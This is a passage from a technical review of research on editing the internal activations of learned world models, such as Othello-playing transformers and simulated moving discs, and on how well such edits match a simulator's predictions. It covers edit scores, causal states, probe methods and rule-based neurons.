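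Some of the requested velocity changes are smaller than the allowed errors. The changes are 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, while the error limit on the edited velocity without contact is between 0.14 and 0.16, depending on the object and direction. A model that predicted the original trajectory perfectly, unaffected by the edit, would therefore meet this limit for the two smaller changes. It would also meet the limit of 0.287 for the next 12 steps, since missing a change of 0.132 gives an error of at most about 0.20.

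If the three sizes are equally common, up to two thirds of the cases without contact could pass with no edit. That is below the required 80%, so the no-edit control would still fail as intended. But such a high pass rate without an edit would make the reported pass rates less impressive, especially the third model's 71.1%. Results for the largest change alone would be more informative.

The same problem may explain Liu and Chen's results from editing positions. They moved one object by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 in the three development models. The intended edit met the basic criteria in all three, but so did random changes and no edit, and no model passed the comparison with edits to the wrong object. Under the limits in the table, a model could fail to apply even the 0.20 shift and still pass when there was no contact. Liu and Chen rightly don't count the position edits as successes, but the failure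 doesn't show that the models lack editable positions.

A fairer score would compare the change an edit causes with the change it should cause. Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, do this for a model of interacting objects. They subtract the model's unedited rollout from its edited one, do the same for the simulator, and measure the cosine similarity of the two differences:

Δŷ = ŷ_edit − ŷ_original, Δy* = y*_edit − y*_original.

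The model's ordinary prediction errors largely cancel in the subtraction. In the reported tests, those errors were 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of the edit, enough to hide it in a score based on the final positions. An edit that does nothing scores zero. Cosine similarity ignores size, though, so an edit that moves every object in the right direction but only half as far as it should still gets the maximum score.

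### What the recurrent model had learned

Unlike the Rayworld model, Liu and Chen's model was trained on data that was half counterfactual trajectories, in which an object's velocity changes suddenly between steps 5 and 9 and the motion continues from there. It had therefore learned to follow a new state that its history did not predict. The edit directions also came from comparing trajectories with and without such changes. The difference from Rayworld may be due as much to the training data as to the recurrent architecture.

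Liu and Chen trained another version on ordinary trajectories only. When an observation changed both velocity components of an object, this version met the criteria in 88.1% of cases, so a model can follow many sudden changes without being trained on them. But they did not edit this version's hidden state, so it is unknown whether their method would work on it.

They tested whether edits combine by requesting changes in both velocity components of the same object, using directions and a regression fitted only to changes in a single component. In models trained on single counterfactual changes, 90.1% of cases passed, with a rollout error of 0.157. In models also trained on double changes, 98.0% passed, with an error of 0.125.

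The edit starts in four directions of the hidden state but spreads through the rest of it within one step. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to one step of the model and found that less than 3% of the strength of the response remained in the original four directions. A researcher who checked only those directions after a step might conclude that the edit had disappeared, even though the objects were following the edited path.

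The model receives no observations after the edit, so its success does not show that an edit can persist when later observations contradict it. One could test this by showing the model a frame from the original trajectory at step 8. The correct response is less obvious than in a simulator, because a model that estimates the state from observations should revise its estimate when a reliable observation contradicts it.

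An edit can also persist because of the model's design. Sood and Lee's model infers a set of numbers for each pair of objects and computes the force between them from those numbers. It keeps the numbers fixed for the whole rollout, so an edit that removes a force lasts. In models that recompute the interaction at every step, a similar edit would last only one step. Sood and Lee also build the simulator's update rule into their model, so it learns the forces but not how they change the motion.

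### Edits in learned video games

Models that generate video game frames would be a natural place to test longer rollouts. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) edited such a model of the Atari game Breakout by moving its activations along probe directions for the ball and paddle. Stronger edits changed the next prediction more, with correlations of at least 0.96. These correlations don't show that the ball or paddle moved to the right place, since a larger change in almost any direction the model responds to would have a larger effect. Zhang compared the edited prediction with the unedited one rather than with the game, and did not run the model for further steps after the edit, so the experiment doesn't answer any of the three questions about persistence.

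In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one edit and then let the model generate eight more frames. They used DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise; DreamerV3, which is recurrent; and STORM, which uses a transformer. The edits were meant to correct prediction errors, so the target was what happened in the game, not an altered world.

As a reference, Yao and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those it computes from the real frame. This correction improved predictions, averaged over the next eight frames, in all nine combinations of model and task, but the benefit often faded. For STORM on the platform game CoinRun, it raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4% at the edited frame. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the correction and 61.3% without it.

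Ten methods that had to estimate the correction without seeing the real frame mostly did much worse. For one adapted from Liu and Chen, the average gain over eight frames ranged from −0.10 to +1.09 percentage points across the nine combinations, compared with +0.92 to +10.76 for the reference. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage, because Yao and colleagues had only 15 to 36 training events per task to fit it, while Liu and Chen used 1,024 pairs of hidden states.

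To trace how the corrections lasted, Yao and colleagues also restored parts of the edited model to their unedited values, one at a time, and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. The newest generated frame carried the benefit forward in DIAMOND, the recurrent memory did in DreamerV3, and both did in STORM. An edit can therefore last in a model without recurrent memory if the frame it produces has enough influence on the next prediction. In Rayworld, one changed frame did not outweigh the earlier ones.

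Finally, they trained an edit to improve the next four frames as well as the current one. This helped somewhat, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Such training may make edits more useful, but it also makes their success weaker evidence about the model, because the edits have been fitted to produce the later frames on which researchers judge them.

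## The same network trained on different worlds

The studies above differ in their models, training data and scores as well as their worlds, so comparing them can't show why an edit works in one world and fails in another. Brodjian and colleagues isolate the effect of the world by training the same network on one world at a time and keeping everything else fixed. Any difference in how well edits work should then come from the world.

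The network is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. The researchers train a separate copy from scratch for each world, for 780,000 steps on 18 million sequences. Only the input and output layers differ between Othello and Rayworld, the simulation of two moving discs. For each world, the researchers fit the same kinds of probe and inverse map, edit the activations at step 20 of 1,000 new sequences, and compute the Edit Index and Edit Fidelity. A method succeeds if its Edit Index reaches +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity reaches 0.25.

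Poor prediction can't explain the failures, because every model closes at least 99% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the sequence and the best possible one.

### Four sets of rules for Othello

The Othello variants change where a player may place a disc, whether enclosed discs flip, or both.

| Rule set | Where a disc may go | Do enclosed discs flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it encloses opposing discs | Yes |
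| Adjacent, flips | Next to one of the player's own discs, including diagonally | Yes |
| Adjacent, no flips | Next to one of the player's own discs, including diagonally | No |
| Standard, no flips | Where it encloses opposing discs | No |

Under the adjacent rules with flips, a square's legality depends only on its neighbours, and a move flips 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. Black's opening move D3 still turns D4 black and leaves White with one disc, on E5. White may play any of the five empty squares around E5: D6, E6, F4, F5 and F6. Recolouring D4 white also makes the empty squares around D4 (C3, C4, C5 and E3) legal.

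Without flips, a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. In the adjacent game, one can tell that colour from whether the disc's move number is odd or even, as long as nobody has passed.

In the standard game without flips, a disc's colour depends only on its square. The rows and columns of the starting position alternate between black and white, while each diagonal contains a single colour. A player can therefore enclose a disc only along a row or column, and the new disc always lands two squares from another disc of its own colour. This continues the alternating pattern, so every game fills in the same checkerboard.

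The next table gives the Edit Index, with Edit Fidelity in brackets. The probe columns give the skill of linear probes.

| Rule set | Probe on move list | Probe on model | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steps | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
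| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |

All three methods succeed on standard Othello. Only the inverse map succeeds in the game with adjacent placement and flips, and none of the methods succeeds in games without flips. Probes can read the board in every case, but without flips they can read it equally well from the move list. For the standard game without flips, a probe on an untrained network also scores 1.000.

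The two adjacent games have the same legal moves for any board and player, because flipping affects only what happens after a move. The inverse map's drop from +0.66 to −0.03 between the two games must therefore come from how the model keeps track of colours, not from how legal moves depend on them.

Some of the failing scores are unstable. When Brodjian and colleagues retrained the models with other random seeds, the Edit Index of successful methods had a standard deviation of at most 0.034. For the inverse map on the adjacent game without flips, the standard deviation was 0.42, so its Edit Index of −0.03 is only a rough figure.

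### Are the failures due to impossible boards?

Recolouring one disc in a game without flips always produces a board that no game can reach, since the sequence of turns fixes how many discs each colour has. This may only partly explain the failures. Reachability made little difference in standard Othello, as described earlier, but it mattered somewhat in the adjacent game with flips, where the inverse map scored +0.78 on reachable boards and +0.61 on unreachable ones.

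To create reachable boards without flips, the researchers recoloured one black and one white disc together, which keeps the number of each colour the same. They also refitted the inverse map using only boards from step 20, the step at which they make the edits. The adjacent game without flips gave these results:

| Discs recoloured | Reachable board? | Steps used to fit the map | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
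|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | All | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Two | Yes | All | +0.88 | 0.78 |
| Two | No | All | +0.65 | 0.08 |
| One | No | Step 20 only | +0.86 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the map fitted at step 20 succeeds on the same unreachable boards where the general map failed. This contradicts what the first three rows suggest, that the map works only on reachable boards.

The general map may use the balance of colours to infer whose turn it is. If nobody has passed, the players have equally many discs after an even number of moves, and the player to move has one fewer after an odd number. Recolouring one disc changes this balance, while recolouring one of each colour preserves it. At step 20 the balance is almost always the same, so a map fitted there has no such cue to learn. Brodjian and colleagues do not test this explanation.

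The map fitted at step 20 works only under narrow conditions. Its Edit Index was +0.86 at step 18 and +0.73 at step 22, but between −0.22 and −0.30 at odd steps, when the other player moves. Fitting probes at step 20 helped much less. The pseudoinverse edit reached an Edit Index of +0.26, and gradient steps still failed.

Another experiment suggests that this model doesn't collect all the colours in one place. When the researchers wrote the inverse map's output both at the current position and at the position in the move list where the recoloured disc was played, the general map's Edit Index rose to +0.40. Writing only at the earlier position did not work. Colours never change in this game, so the later layers may look up some of them from the original moves, which editing the last vector doesn't change.

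Every method, including two-disc edits, failed on the standard game without flips. In training, a white disc never appears on a black disc's square. The model can predict perfectly from which squares are occupied and whose turn it is, so it never has to represent colour separately.

### Moving discs seen as rows of pixels

A Rayworld frame consists of 128 brightness values, one for each ray an observer casts into an area that widens with distance. Each value is the brightness of the nearest disc the ray hits, 0.4 for one disc and 0.8 for the other, or 0 if it hits neither. The model can infer a disc's distance from how many rays it covers, which is about 32 at a distance of 4 and about 16 at a distance of 8.

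The simulator stores each disc's position and velocity, eight numbers in all. An edit moves one disc to a random unoccupied position and leaves both velocities unchanged. Every edited state is possible, so unreachable states cannot affect the results here.

Brodjian and colleagues vary what the model can observe. In one version, discs vanish for up to 12 frames. Others use larger discs and between 5 and 128 rays. The researchers also try a probe that predicts a disc's position as a category, based on which rays the disc covers, instead of as coordinates. An edit then switches the disc from one category to another.

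| Description of position | World | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steps | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 128 rays | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Coordinates | 128 rays, vanishing discs | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Coordinates | 128 rays, larger discs | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.57 |
| Coordinates | 16 rays | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Coordinates | 8 rays | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Coordinates | 5 rays | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
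| Categories | 128 rays, larger discs | −0.31 | +0.31 | +0.64 |
| Categories | 16 rays | −0.06 | +0.28 | +0.82 |
| Categories | 8 rays | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.87 |
| Categories | 5 rays | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

With coordinates, both probe methods fail in every version and the inverse map succeeds in every version. With categories, gradient steps succeed at 8 and 5 rays, and the pseudoinverse succeeds at 5.

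Coordinates may work badly because a linear probe has only one direction for "further right". Moving a disc right should darken some pixels and light up others, and which ones depends on where the disc starts and ends. Categories give each place its own direction, so an edit can remove the disc from one place and add it at another. This explanation is only partial, because gradient steps also fail, even though they use a nonlinear probe whose direction can change with the disc's position.

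A further test on the 8-ray model supports the idea that the categories themselves matter. Replacing each position with the centre of its category, but still predicting coordinates, left the score for gradient steps at −0.05. Predicting categories from evenly spaced grids raised the score to between +0.35 and +0.39, and using one category for each distinct appearance raised it to +0.59. The finest of the three grids scored highest among them, even though the probe predicted its categories poorly, with a skill of 0.21.

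The researchers also ruled out several technical explanations for why probe edits of coordinates failed. The edits still failed when the researchers shaded the discs smoothly, so that the slightest movement changed the pixels. They also failed with five observers around the arena, and with a model that reads tokens, as the Othello model does, with each whole frame as a token.

### What the inverse map writes

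The inverse map's success in Rayworld seems to show that positions can control the model's behavior. To find out what the map puts into the activations, Brodjian and colleagues wrote its output after each layer in turn. For comparison, they ran the model on a full history from the edited world and copied its last activation vector.

| Where the edit is written | Inverse map, Edit Index | Copied activations, Edit Index |
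|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| After layer 1 | +0.06 | +0.41 |
| After layer 2 | +0.29 | +0.59 |
| After layer 3 | +0.44 | +0.77 |
| After layer 4 | +0.54 | +0.86 |
| After layer 5 | +0.57 | +0.89 |
| After layer 6 | +0.59 | +0.90 |
| After layer 7 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| After layer 8 | +0.55 | +0.91 |

In Othello, the same kind of edit worked only after layers 4 and 5. Rayworld has no such narrow range.

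The researchers then passed the activations from each layer straight to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3 and most of the frame after layer 5. They conclude that the model shifts its recent frames forward and gradually refines the result into the next frame, without first computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map writes a partly finished picture of the next frame rather than a position.

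The result after layer 8 supports this reading. Only the linear output layer follows, so the map must already have computed most of the picture from the simulator's state. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw the next frame from the state, scored +0.61 on its own output, about the same as the inverse map's best score. In standard Othello, by contrast, the map fails after layer 8 because it relies on later layers to compute the legal moves.

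The map does more than replace the latest frame. Replacing one real input frame with a frame from the edited world gave −0.09, replacing two gave +0.36 and replacing three gave +0.63. Overwriting a single activation vector thus had about the same effect as replacing three input frames.

### Causal states

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how much a process's past reveals about its future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that causal states are the smallest summary of the past that still allows accurate prediction. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the idea to processes with inputs from outside, such as a camera's future viewpoints. Histories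 x and x′ then share a causal state if

P(future observations | x, u) = P(future observations | x′, u) for every sequence of future inputs u.

In Othello with random play, two orders of moves that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, share a causal state, so a model doesn't need to keep track of which order occurred. In Rayworld, two slightly different disc positions may light the same rays now and in every later frame, in which case a model doesn't need to represent the difference.

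The simulator's state predicts as well as the full history, so a causal state never needs more detail than the simulator's state and may need less. If it needs less, representing every simulator variable would not improve predictions, so training does not favor doing so, even in a larger model. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that because Othello's flips are complicated, few summaries simpler than the board predict as well as the board does, whereas in Rayworld it is easier to predict from the frames.

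The definition specifies which histories a model must distinguish but not how its activations should represent them. In the adjacent game without flips, the legal moves depend on disc colours, so an accurate model must account for them, yet probe edits fail. More detailed observations don't reliably help. Five observers distinguish positions that look identical to one observer, which makes the causal state more detailed. Even so, the probe edits scored only +0.02 and −0.10.

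Causal states also contain the information needed to predict the whole future, while a transformer's activations at one position may serve only the next prediction, because the model can access the history again later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found signs of this in Othello. They took models that predict moves and trained them further to output the board. Even when a predicted board had mistakes, it often had the same legal moves as the true one. They separately trained the models on small sets of games with random yes-or-no labels for each board. The models gave more similar answers to different boards if those boards had the same legal moves.

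In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) showed that an Othello model keeps information about squares that don't affect the next move. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance, and the gap grew in deeper layers. To find out why the model keeps this information, the researchers divided each training update into three parts. One comes from the next prediction, another from later predictions that read the current position, and the third from using the same weights at every position. For these squares, the first part had no clear effect, while the other two encouraged the model to represent them.

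Models can also represent uncertainty about the world. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A linear map from the activations recovered the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. In a world like Rayworld, where the frames don't fully determine the positions, a model could at best compute such probabilities. The experiment did not test edits to the represented probabilities against a simulator.

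### Hiding the next viewpoint

If a model represents only what prediction requires, a prediction task that requires more should make its state easier to edit. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by drawing every Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The model reads a frame first and learns the viewpoint for the frame it must predict only at the next position.

In the main version, the position that receives the viewpoint can read only the position before it. The activations at that earlier position must therefore contain enough information to draw the next frame from any viewpoint. In a control version, the model can reread the whole history after it receives the viewpoint.

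| Model | Viewpoint | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rays | Fixed | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays | Hidden, whole history available later | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 8 rays | Hidden, only one position available later | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 128 rays | Fixed | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays | Hidden, only one position available later | +0.20 | +0.14 |

Both probe methods now succeed on coordinates in the 8-ray world, with Edit Fidelity scores of 0.41 and 0.37. In the 128-ray world they improve but still fail. The inverse map works in the restricted 8-ray model only when the researchers write its output after several layers, in which case it reaches +0.84.

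The control shows that hiding the viewpoint is not enough if the model can look back at the history. It doesn't show that hiding the viewpoint is necessary, because the successful version also forces all the information through one position. Brodjian and colleagues do not report results for a model with a fixed viewpoint and the same restriction, which would separate the two effects. The theory predicts that probe edits to this model would still fail, because the position would only have to hold the next frame from a known viewpoint.

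### One network with several rule sets

Chawla and colleagues train each of their mixed models on 40 million games, half played under one set of rules and half under another. Both sets of rules use the same kind of move list, but the same moves can produce different boards.

Suppose E6, F6 and G6 are white, H6 is black, and black plays D6. In standard Othello, the three white discs turn black. In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the outer two, E6 and G6, turn black. In another variant, DelFlank, all three are removed. DelFlank also starts from a different position and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.

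Chawla and colleagues fitted separate linear probes to each game and edited the board by adding probe directions at every layer. Edits made with the other game's probes were nearly as effective as edits made with the matching probes. The probe directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The similarity between standard Othello and DelFlank was only about 0.67, but the edits still transferred. They conclude that the model uses a mostly shared representation of the board.

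The success of edits in DelFlank is surprising, because probe edits failed in the adjacent game with flips, which has a similar rule for placing discs. Also training on standard Othello may have made the mixed model's internal board easier to edit. But DelFlank has a different capture rule, and the two studies used different editing methods and scores, so we can't tell from them whether the mixed training explains the difference.

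Some move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The correct prediction then combines the two sets of legal moves:

P(m) = pP₁(m) + (1 − p)P₂(m).

P₁ and P₂ are the predictions of the two simulators, and p is the probability that the list comes from the first game. An edit to one disc therefore needs a target board for each game and a value of p.

Edits can also change the model's representation of which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Before the edit, the standard Othello moves received 48% of this probability. Editing a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. For standard Othello and DelFlank, the effective edits were in earlier layers, 2 and 3.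 Editing layer 2 also raised the accuracy of a probe for the DelFlank board at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so changing the rules affected how later layers represented the board.

A final variant, Iago, keeps the rules of standard Othello but scrambles the token for each square. The probe directions for the two games initially had almost nothing in common, but a rotation raised their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The researchers also applied one rotation to the activations from a standard game and got nearly normal predictions for the matching Iago game at every layer except the last. This shows that the two representations have the same structure, though the model might still store them separately.

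### Other differences between worlds and networks

The worlds of Brodjian and colleagues also differ in difficulty. In standard Othello, the best possible prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 7 or 8 equally likely moves, compared with about 11 in the adjacent game without flips. The number of legal moves changed by a single recolouring can also differ between sets of rules. The scores adjust for some of this by comparing each edit with the unedited prediction. Greater difficulty alone can't explain the Othello results, since edits work best in the game with the most complicated flips.

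Every world uses a transformer with the same number of layers, so a different network might produce a different pattern. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The study trained separate transformers on random walks across the same grid, with one endpoint, two possible endpoints, or obstacles. After the first attention step, the well-trained transformers represented the walker's position almost identically, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97. Later layers adapted this representation to the rules of each walk. Recurrent networks predicted the next step equally well but did not separate position from prediction. The study used only probes, so it is unknown whether the separation makes positions easier to edit.

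All the scores in this comparison also measure only the next prediction. A model could therefore pass the test in both adjacent versions of Othello and still apply the wrong rule for flipping discs, because that mistake would appear only after another move.

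## Partial effects and what they reveal

Many of the edits described so far have some effect without matching the simulator. In the Othello variant with adjacent placement and flips, for example, the pseudoinverse edit had an average Edit Index of +0.35. That average could mean that the edit worked completely in about two thirds of cases and did nothing in the rest, or that every prediction moved about two thirds of the way to the correct one.

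### Splitting a result into its parts

After Black opens with D3, the edit that turns D4 white should add D2, D6 and F4 to the model's predicted moves, remove C3, and keep C5 and E3. A move counts as predicted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The table shows three ways this edit could partly work over many similar cases.

| Outcome | Average Edit Index | Average Edit Fidelity | New moves predicted | Old move dropped | Other squares wrong |
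|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete change in half the cases, none in the rest | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Halfway change in every case | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Correct on the four changed squares, but E3's probability goes to H8 | +1 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 2 |

The first two rows have the same averages for a general reason. Suppose the output is a blend of the old answer and the new one, with weight λ on the new, and the unedited model was right about the original board. Then

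Edit Index = 2λ − 1 and Edit Fidelity = λ.

An edit that works completely in a share λ of cases and does nothing in the others has exactly the same averages. To tell the two patterns apart, a researcher can estimate λ for each case separately:

λ = (q − p_old) · (p_new − p_old) / ‖p_new − p_old‖².

Here q is the edited output, and p_old and p_new are the simulator's answers for the original and target boards. Values of λ near 0 and 1 indicate an edit that either works or fails, while values around 0.5 indicate a weak change everywhere. Any difference between q and the blend of p_old and p_new with that λ is another kind of error, such as a side effect.

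Published averages already show some of these other errors. Under either pattern, Edit Fidelity should equal (1 + Edit Index) / 2. For the pseudoinverse edit on standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues report an Edit Index of +0.82, which would imply an Edit Fidelity of 0.91, but the actual figure was 0.70. The gap is much larger for two-disc edits to unreachable boards in the adjacent game without flips, where the inverse map's Edit Index of +0.65 would imply 0.83, but the actual figure was 0.08. The edit moved the changed squares most of the way to the new answer but spoiled much of the rest of the prediction.

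It would also help to sort the wrong moves by type. Cao and colleagues divide illegal Othello moves into moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. Linear probes on the unedited model's activations can tell these types apart. After an edit, moves to occupied squares would suggest that the edit had damaged the model's record of which squares are empty, while moves that only the opponent could make would suggest an error in its record of whose discs are whose. Cao and colleagues have not applied their categories to edited models.

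### Mixed beliefs and intermediate predictions

An edit that produces a weak change in every case may have written a state halfway between two others, so a weak change is not always an error. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested such states in small transformers in *Beliefs in Feedback*. The training sequences come from two random processes that exchange symbols. The symbols only partly reveal each process's hidden states, so even an ideal observer has only a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after any sequence and the exact probabilities of the next symbols, so it serves the same purpose as a simulator.

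The researchers fitted a linear map from the beliefs about both processes to the activations after the last layer. To change the belief about one process from b to b′, they added E(b′ − b), where E is the part of the map for that process. They scored the edit by how much of the gap to the correct prediction it closed:

1 − KL(edited output ‖ target) / KL(unedited output ‖ target).

Full edits closed about 98% of the gap. The researchers then mixed the old and new beliefs in different proportions, and each edit closed 81% to 99% of the gap to the exact prediction for the mixed belief. When the mix was equal, the output was 16 to 56 times as far from the nearer unmixed prediction as from the mixed one, measured by KL divergence.

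The edit comes after the last layer, so only a normalisation, a linear map and a softmax follow it. Almost any such output step would turn a mixed state into some intermediate prediction. The close match to Bayes' rule is stronger evidence that the output step uses the beliefs correctly, but it doesn't show whether earlier layers could compute with a mixed belief.

The method did worse in two setups that included a different kind of process. In one of them, the edited output was further from the target than the unedited output, for a score of −41%. Keeping the edit out of the directions that encode the other process raised the score to 14%. Interference between the two beliefs therefore explains part of the failure, but Ehrlich and colleagues do not know what explains the rest.

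In Othello, the move list determines the board, so the model never has to predict from a disc that is half black and half white. A half-strength edit might still create such a state. If the later layers treat it as uncertainty about the disc, λ should rise smoothly with edit strength, and the output should stay close to a blend of the simulator's two answers. If the later layers contain neurons that respond only above a threshold, different moves should abruptly appear in or vanish from the output at different strengths.

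### Removing the record of a flip

Nanda and colleagues found a partial effect when they edited a variable that the rules use only as an intermediate step. They trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the last move had flipped, and its F1 score reached 97% at the best layer. In each test case they chose one of those discs at random and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, without adding a direction for either colour. The target was the board with that disc back in its old colour.

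The average number of top-N errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of 71%. Adding a colour direction, as in the ordinary recolouring edits, removed 96% of the errors. Because top-N errors come in pairs, these averages imply that at most 84% of cases had an error before the edit and at most 24% had one after it. In at least 16% of cases, then, the unedited predictions already matched the target, so those cases could not test the edit. It is unclear whether the cases that still had errors after the edit were complete failures or mostly correct predictions with one wrong move.

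The model may work out a disc's current colour partly from the record of a flip and partly from other information. Or the "flipped" direction may overlap with the colour directions, so that subtracting it is just a weaker way to recolour the disc. Repeating the edit with the overlapping part removed would distinguish between these explanations.

An eight-layer transformer can't apply the flips from up to sixty moves one after another, as a conventional program would. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar suggests that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the move list. A record of the latest flips could then correct copied colours that are out of date, which would explain why removing that record has a large but incomplete effect.

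### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the model computes the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues applied two readouts to every layer. One was their board probe, and the other was the model's own output map, which normally turns the last layer's activations into move scores. They recorded the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the top N moves were all legal.

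From about move 30, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Requiring all 64 squares to be read correctly is strict, since a move depends on only a few of them. But the pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares, or a minimal set of discs that makes each legal move legal.

Late in the game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may be able to predict legal moves from which squares are empty and what surrounds them. Recolouring a disc doesn't change which squares are empty, so if this shortcut alone determined the output, board edits should have little effect on it.

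But the edits after move 30 described earlier left an average of only 0.112 errors, down from 1.988, so at most 11.2% of the edited predictions contain an error. The final prediction depends on the disc colours even when a correct list of moves appears early. Nanda and colleagues suggest either that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that its early layers make a rough guess that later layers refine using the board. One could test the second idea by editing the board only after the layer where the moves are already correct.

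### A bag of heuristics

Successful edits do not show how the model computes the board or finds the legal moves. It could do both with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on a 2024 analysis that describes the model as such a collection, a "bag of heuristics".

One neuron in the second layer responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who moved. This rule is often right, because the new disc may have flipped discs along that line, but it is wrong if the move flipped discs only in another direction. In one game, the rule accounted for 20% to 25% of a change in the record of C4 between the first two layers. When the rule gives the wrong colour, later layers usually correct it.

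Other neurons detect legal moves. The 2024 analysis counted 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. It found 610 neurons that each detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 5 to 7 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including all neurons raised coverage to 90.6%. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 4 to 7 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves.

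The 2025 study automated the search by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the last move. The trees fit 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. To test what these neurons do, the researchers chose two line patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other.

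On the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34.4% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% of positions with the other pattern. The neurons therefore help detect the patterns the trees assign to them. But in about two thirds of the targeted positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must contribute too. Counting top-N errors would not have shown nearly all of this, since the model was still right 99.8% of the time by that measure. A weakened legal move usually still ranks above every illegal one.

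A bag of local rules can produce a full match after an edit if every rule reads disc colours from the same internal board, because recolouring one disc then changes the input to all the rules that depend on it. An edit in the middle layers also happens after most of the rules that build the board have run, so its success provides little evidence about those rules.

If the model uses local rules, a missing or unreliable rule should cause mistakes on the same line pattern in many different positions. The 2024 analysis found that the model gives illegal squares next to a disc higher scores than other illegal squares, perhaps because one simple rule is triggered by a neighbouring disc. If so, illegal moves after a weak edit should mostly be next to existing discs.

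Not every part of the model fits this description. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* finds no compact rule for more than half the neurons in the sixth layer, and notes that the copying of colours between positions, which Maar describes, isn't a set of local rules.

### States with the same permitted moves

A model could also pass a next-move test without representing every difference between boards. Vafa and colleagues (2025) found signs that sequence models group together states that allow the same next moves.

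In their simplest world, a walker stands on one of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay. Stepping left is illegal at position 1, and stepping right is illegal at position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 permit all three moves, so editing the model's state from position 2 to position 3 should not change its next prediction. The difference appears after the walker steps left, because a second step left is illegal if it started at position 2 but legal if it started at position 3.

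Vafa and colleagues used random yes-or-no labels to compare an Othello transformer that had already learned to predict moves with one that started from random weights. The two were about equally consistent when different games led to the same board, scoring 0.703 and 0.708. The model trained on moves scored 0.624 on separating different boards, while the one that started from random weights scored 0.843, so learning to predict moves had made the model more likely to treat different boards alike.

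A model of planetary orbits showed a similar gap between prediction and understanding. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, but when it was trained further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, incorrect law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These tests measure what a model learns most easily in a new task, which may differ from what it represents while predicting moves. The middle layers of an Othello model could contain a full board while the last layers, which produce the new answers, contain little more than the legal moves. The results are therefore compatible with successful board edits in the middle layers. But they point to a gap in how those edits were tested. The benchmarks of Brodjian and colleagues exclude every edit that doesn't change the legal moves, and those edits would distinguish a model that keeps the whole board from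 one that keeps only the legal moves.

Affordance packing in the taxi models creates a related blind spot, since a wrong location may permit the same turns as the right one.

### Six explanations for a partial match

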